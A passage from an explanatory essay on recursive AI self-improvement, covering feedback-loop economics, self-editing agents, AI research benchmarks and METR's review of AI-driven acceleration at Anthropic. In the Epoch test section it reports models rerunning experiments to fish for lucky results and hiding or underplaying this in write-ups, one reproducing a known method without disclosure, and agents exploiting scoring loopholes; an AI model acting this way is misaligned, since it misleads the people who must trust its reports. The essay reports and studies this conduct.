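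They don't know whether those conditions hold. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and artificial researchers might get better at it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of labour and experimental compute to try to measure how easily labour can replace compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

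Cunningham and colleagues add an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute. Capability is C = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100 and A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing to capability until the laboratory buys more chips. Past progress in algorithms has favoured large models. That may be because laboratories expected more compute each year and looked for algorithms that would use it. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for algorithms that don't need more compute, and find them.

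Data could run short too. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can often test a change quickly, but it suits biology less because experiments there are slow and expensive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data limits would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

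Some tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at human speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however many machines did the rest. In a September 2026 comment, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that people can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but that the work between those tasks is hard to formalise and will stay with humans. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, and that their output has risen only moderately.

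Chan and colleagues reply that the tenth could shrink. They cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, in which an explosion can still happen if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. Davidson and Korinek are also among Chan's co-authors. The model shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they matter. A hardware loop would also be slower than the software-only process behind the 17-month figure.

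The last friction, which Ord stressed, is the time it takes to build each generation. A large training run can last three months or more, and in the 17-month calculation, A's third doubling already takes less time than that. If no doubling could take less than three months, AI research would never go faster than one and a half times its present pace. That minimum is too strict, because one training run can combine several improvements and developers can keep improving a model after its main training. More efficient training would also shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much any of this can reduce the delay.

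If these frictions kept software improvements alone from speeding up progress, AI could still speed it up by designing better chips or building more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip design and chip production as separate feedback loops with longer delays, and argues that an explosion combining both with software would very likely accelerate eventually. The longer delays would give people more time to respond.

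### How strong the loop is now

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*, and Chan and colleagues treat it as a precondition for a software-driven explosion.

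The test multiplies three *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. The condition is

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. They set the first factor to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing roughly threefold a year. They put the third factor at about 6.5, which means algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. The loop sustains itself if an extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to the newer model would have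 had to raise the company's research productivity by 15%.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and human labour is only one of the inputs to research.

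Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion, though. The first factor is essentially r, except that research effort now includes chips as well as labour. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, it grows more than sixfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, the threshold then falls from 15% to about 9%, which matches the engineers' reports. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. They expect the productivity gain per point to rise as well, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

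A second method in the same paper gives a much weaker feedback loop. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more copies of a model implies that an extra point on the index has about the same effect as 15% to 30% more AI labour. The effect on research as a whole is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI, which laboratories do not publish. If the share were a tenth, an extra point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. The share would have to be at least half. It is rising fast from a low base. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

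### The sceptics' case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sums up the rest of Naam's case: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, faster progress would need exponentially more compute and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating so far.

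The second and third points depend on how steeply returns diminish. If the speed of progress rose only with the tenth root of resources, doubling the speed would take 1,024 times the resources. But any such curve describes years in which people did most of the research, and it may not hold once better software supplies the labour, which is the situation Chan and colleagues model. The first point describes present systems and may soon be out of date. The fourth is now disputed, because METR has concluded from private data that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

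Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This finding alone does not contradict Chan and colleagues, whose β of 1.01 already means that ideas quickly get harder to find. To contradict them, Garicano and Imas would need to show that the difficulty grows faster than an automated workforce would.

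Earlier sceptics doubted that a lack of intelligence was what limited progress. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017, and Yudkowsky answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's own summary, in which he argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He held that our surroundings, not our brains, currently limit what our intelligence can do. In the model's terms, he was claiming that extra research labour achieves little unless something else grows with it. The argument about compute for experiments is a narrower version of this claim, with the advantage that laboratories could test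 it.

An older post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives a mathematical version of the objection. It compares machine design to chess, where adding computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The post says that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess in this way, and that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion.

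The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics, in remarks that Smith quotes. Within a few years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because in both fields a machine can check results and practise thousands of times. He thinks algorithmic progress will speed up radically once AI matches the best human researchers.

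Cunningham and colleagues partly agree. They argue that the feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and that work using these skills is easier to check than most other work. They therefore consider an acceleration more likely in the near term in these narrow capabilities, which speed up AI research, than in the broad ones that raise economic output. AI could then advance rapidly in software and mathematics while improving slowly at messier work. Steps 1 and 2 would have come true in the laboratory, but most of the displacement in step 5 would still depend on whether the narrow skills carried over to other occupations.

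## Programs that rewrite programs, and tests of whether AI can invent

In 2003 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would literally "re-design itself", in Hawking's phrase, by rewriting its own code once it had proved that the rewrite would raise its expected success. Proving that a change to a large program will help is usually much harder than making the change. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a practical version could not be built until capable language-model agents arrived.

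Engineers got around this by replacing the proof with a test. Their systems make a change, run the new version and keep it if it scores well. This works only where a computer can do the scoring, and even then the systems have been allowed to rewrite only part of themselves.

### Evolving the code that trains a model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and an automatic evaluator to choose among them. The user supplies a description of the problem, a first program (which can be crude), and the evaluator, which runs each candidate and returns a score. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs in its collection, has the language model alter them, scores the results and adds the best to the collection, then repeats the process. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural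 selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its own Gemini models. The system found a better way to break large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that part of the code 23% faster and shortened training by 1%. The two figures imply that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time.

Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so an AI system had helped build its own successor. But the gain was small. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assumed, ordinary progress adds another 1% about every two days. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

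AlphaEvolve could rewrite only the code that a user gave it, and its search did not alter the underlying language models. People chose the problem and wrote the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the same division of labour when engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a method of computing on encrypted data. Working out what to score can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

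The loop is fairly easy to reproduce. An open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, according to *CodeEvolve* (2025).

### An agent that edits itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, comes closer to Hawking's phrase because it edits its own program. It begins as a simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and the parent modifies its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive only if it can still edit code. Because the archive keeps mediocre agents as well as good ones, later rounds can build on agents that at first looked unpromising.

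*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that its agents' share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and began generating several solutions and picking the best one. Scores rose less in a comparison run where the original agent wrote all the modifications, which suggests that the improved agents had also become better at improving agents. This is small-scale evidence for the feedback in step 2.

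The agent could change its tools, instructions and working routine, but not the language model that wrote the code or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. All its gains therefore came from making better use of the same model, and Ord expects such gains to run out quickly.

Later systems loosen some of these limits. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. An agent that scores high on programming tasks does not necessarily produce better agents, which is a small-scale version of Chalmers's worry about proportionality. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task. All of these systems mainly modify the software around a language model.

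### When one model trains another

Changing the model requires training it. In *post-training*, developers teach a language model that has already learned to predict text to follow instructions and solve problems. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model, had helped post-train a smaller model called Luna and saved researchers several weeks. Sol worked on its own from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

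This changed a model's settings, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do. But Luna is smaller and cheaper than Sol, so Sol had not built its own successor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for both models, puts them below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

PostTrainBench scores AI agents on how well they can post-train small language models for question-answering tests in a fixed time. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, reports that a system from the startup Intology beat the human baseline when it had a huge amount of compute. Agents may use any technique that works, including familiar ones.

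### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, a research group, set a harder version of the problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a post-training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen.

The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model using feedback on its own mistakes. If a model writes a program that crashes, ordinary training uses only the fact that the attempt failed. The new method has the same model reassess each piece of its first attempt using the error message, then trains it towards those revised judgements.

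GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to find something comparable to the human method. They had no internet access and had to improve on a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15% of that gain, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Owen and Bye conclude that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

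Fable 5's result may understate its ability. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a method has no effect and its results follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their methods. A laboratory that used these agents would need people to check every result, which would use up some of the time the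 agents saved.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training but did not fully match it. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Both models already had the idea, so coming up with ideas cannot have been the only difficulty.

The test so far covers only one invention, and it is a demanding one because Epoch chose a method that had already succeeded. Most human attempts to improve training presumably fail and never become papers. The models fell far short of a good human result, but nobody knows how a typical researcher would have done with the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

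### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher can be good at deciding what to try next without ever inventing a method. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured that skill separately from programming. They keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. In a published example that is not part of the benchmark, the goal is to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as accurately as possible.

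The model under test only describes experiments and interprets their results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs each experiment on a single chip. The budget is 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and budget. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard.

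Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, roughly as if it needed 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

A ratio of computing times can make a small lead look large. Suppose an expert's score rises by 2% between hour 20 and hour 40. A model that scores 2% higher than the expert at every hour will reach the expert's final score at hour 20, so it counts as twice as efficient. This may help explain why two measures of progress in TasteVal differ. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, but their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023.

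The faster trend matters for the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure, because their estimate left out skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added this skill, assuming that it improves as quickly in real laboratories as on their benchmark. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

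Opus 5.5 won without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to classify 540 solutions from 18 models, and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts did not invent anything either, as 20% of their solutions tuned an existing recipe, 8% modified a known component and 72% combined several. Combining known components skillfully seems to be enough to do well on tasks of this size, so TasteVal cannot show whether AI is worse than people at invention.

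*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found almost as little novelty in a different set of AI research tasks. Only three of 252 solutions by AI agents still counted as novel after people checked them. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to produce a new approach that held up.

The best experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at distinguishing real improvements from random variation. They first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

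### Questions that come without a score

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University, gave AI agents research tasks without a score. They obtained the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent running Opus 4.8, and asked original authors to review the results as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and chips for experiments.

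They did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas. Problems began when experiments failed. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches, tested them on artificial changes to the data, and dropped them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, and the reviewer objected that a few failed attempts could not support that conclusion.

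An AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft and noticed many of the flaws that the authors later criticised. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They published the reviews and much of the agents' work so others could judge for themselves. A repeat of the project on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, failed in much the same ways.

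### Why scoring makes such a difference

Newer models do not explain the whole gap between these results. Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, was also among the models Jaffe and Sherburn tested. There it was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, and 0.80 times when it also wrote its own code. The same model nearly matched specialists on one kind of research and failed badly on another. The tests also left very different parts of the work to the AI.

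| Test | What people supplied | What the AI had to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | the problem, a score and a coding agent | the choice of experiments and the conclusions |
| Owen and Bye | the goal, a score and a method to beat | a new method and working code |
| Kirgis and colleagues | a question | a way to answer it, the evidence and the argument |

An agent with weak judgement can still find improvements if it can score its proposals automatically. If one proposal in a hundred is good, an agent that tests a thousand will find about ten improvements without understanding why the other 990 failed. Without a score, somebody has to judge each proposal. Scores also let developers train a model on its own successes, as they already do in mathematics and programming.

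Jaffe and Sherburn tested this directly by hiding the scoring rule on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, since the experts could see their scores. Both models created their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

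A self-improving system therefore needs a score that takes few resources to produce, tracks what people want and is hard to game. Epoch's reruns show what happens when the score is noisy and the agent has unlimited attempts. For open questions, the obvious candidate for scorer is another AI. Developers could train agents against AI reviewers' verdicts if those reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. The AI reviewer in the Princeton study correctly rejected both papers, but the study contained no good AI-written papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

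It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on unscored research. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones. Its example of a deep improvement is Muon, a training technique that people devised in 2024 during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Muon cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. By contrast, an AI system called TTT-Discover made a piece of chip code over 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who set that task thought the system's strategy was similar to the best human one but better executed.

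If enough shallow improvements can replace the deep ones, AI could take over the design of AI without having an original idea. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. They plan to keep watching how much strong performance on scored tasks speeds up progress.

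### What would show that AI designs AI better than people do

Step 1 of Hawking's argument requires AI to become better than people at designing AI. A higher score on TasteVal would not show this, because people choose the problems and write the scoring rules. Epoch's test could come closer to showing it if it covered, say, twenty human methods that the models had never seen. Human teams would also have to attempt the same tasks with the same compute, and independent researchers would have to rerun the winning methods to rule out luck.

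A more direct test would be a contest between an AI system and a strong human team. Each would start with the same model and compute, choose its own problems, and build a successor. Independent evaluators would then compare the successors on tests that neither side had seen. If the AI system won repeatedly, with nobody choosing its directions or filtering its results, step 1 would be true, even if all its improvements were recombinations of known techniques.

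AI can speed up research long before it could win such a contest, because people can choose the questions and judge the answers while agents do the engineering. The agents in the Princeton study could already do the engineering.

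## Anthropic's laboratory, 2025 to 2026: how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, Anthropic also published the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level supervision. That share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

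These figures are relevant to step 1 of Hawking's argument because they show AI taking over parts of AI design. Step 2 is about how fast the resulting models improve, and a laboratory could write eight times as much code without its models improving any faster.

### Counting code and asking staff

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) tried to work out the *labour uplift* behind the figure, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues dispute.

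If researchers spent a share β of their time on code before AI, and AI multiplies their code output by M but helps with nothing else, the uplift in the simplest economic model is M^β. If coding was half the job, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result changed little when he varied how well extra code can substitute for other work.

A line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. In METR's early 2025 trial, programmers' finished changes were between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is 1.83. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to about 2.1. People also have AI write things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents work. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

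Anthropic reports that human review of all this code has become a new bottleneck, and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, with a fourfold labour uplift, Anthropic would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely. Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four.

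People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools, yet thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, but this method, the best for measuring uplift, became unreliable just as the uplift became large enough to matter. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. More and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those were probably the people it helped most, so the trial would have understated the benefit. It was also hard to time people who ran several agents at once.

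METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By October, staff were voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR treated the poll result as very loose evidence.

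Anthropic has also tried to test research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several Claude models to suggest the next step based on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Because the main test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, it is stronger evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones than that any model surpasses a researcher.

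### Measuring the models instead

The alternative is to measure what the laboratory produces instead of how its people work. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about 90 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says that the time horizon of AI models now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

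*METR Time Horizons* attributes the shorter doubling time to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Developers had been putting a growing share of compute into it, which could explain the faster progress without AI speeding up its own development. The post predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that share was already large. Anthropic's three examples don't show acceleration, since the time horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second.

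Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure with existing tasks. Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which METR described as near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

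The Epoch Capabilities Index gets more range by combining many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. Epoch AI chooses these numbers so that the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores that models actually achieved. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, one more unit of capability raises that score to 73%. For a model that already scores 98%, the same unit adds only about one percentage point, which is easy to lose among random variation and badly worded questions. So the index is least certain about the best models, unless the benchmarks include some that are still hard for them.

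Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which also covers models the company has not released. Those models matter here because a laboratory's staff can use a model to build its successor months before the public hears of it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

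The main calculation compares how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison assumes that the old trend would have continued as a straight line on this scale.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

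Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make the headline figure too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less trustworthy than Anthropic's.

Most of the team still judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this judgment on more than the index and limited it to "well-specified tasks", the kind that a computer or another model can grade. The Princeton study of unscored research questions suggests that this limit is important.

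METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more of them. That matches the division of labour in the Princeton study. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". What improves itself is therefore still the whole company, including the people who choose the directions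 and judge the results.

### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the company's reason was that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR did not endorse this reasoning, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

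The hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are what economists would most like to see. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR had concluded that no shortage of compute or data was holding Anthropic back. If METR is right, this is the best evidence so far against the view that a lack of compute for experiments would stop extra research labour from speeding up AI research. But outsiders cannot check the conclusion, and a bottleneck could still appear at ten times the old pace even if there is none at twice that pace.

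METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These disclosures make bias easier to judge, but they cannot make up for the missing evidence.

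### The company's own factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting it. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

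The company's statements have moved towards that line. In April 2026 it said that the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling, and in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version of the same report in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

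METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR said that the public report overall understated the acceleration. Anthropic then said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

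Anthropic's threshold is stricter than METR's main comparison in one way, because it measures against the "fastest sustained rate". METR measured against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and it warned that this may have been a slow period for Anthropic, which would make the ratio larger. So a ratio of 1.9 on METR's scale could be lower on Anthropic's.

Almost all the evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and the assessment appeared in the same month as the company's planned share sale, when it had an obvious interest in being seen as the company whose AI builds better AI. That is a good reason to discount the staff polls and the counts of code. It is a weaker reason to discount the August report, which gave the public a lower impression of Anthropic's speed than the company's private estimate supported. Anthropic also had a reason to play down the acceleration, because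 admitting a doubling would have meant admitting that it had crossed a line in its own safety policy.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI had published its own numbers two months earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern. This system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

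In mid-August, OpenAI's research department got 3.1 working days from AI agents for every working day from a person. The figures appear in a Chinese news report on OpenAI's announcement, 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026). Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the people. The median researcher was using about $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

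The ratio counts only hours, so it does not show that research output has quadrupled. With an eight-hour working day, 3.1 agent days are about 25 hours, or one agent per researcher running day and night. Some of those hours may produce a breakthrough and others a failed run. OpenAI itself expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such measures. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), also includes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for its own models, and this index is closer to what METR measured at Anthropic.

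OpenAI's figures support the claim that researchers at more than one laboratory now give a lot of work to AI, but they are not enough to show that the pace of progress has doubled anywhere.

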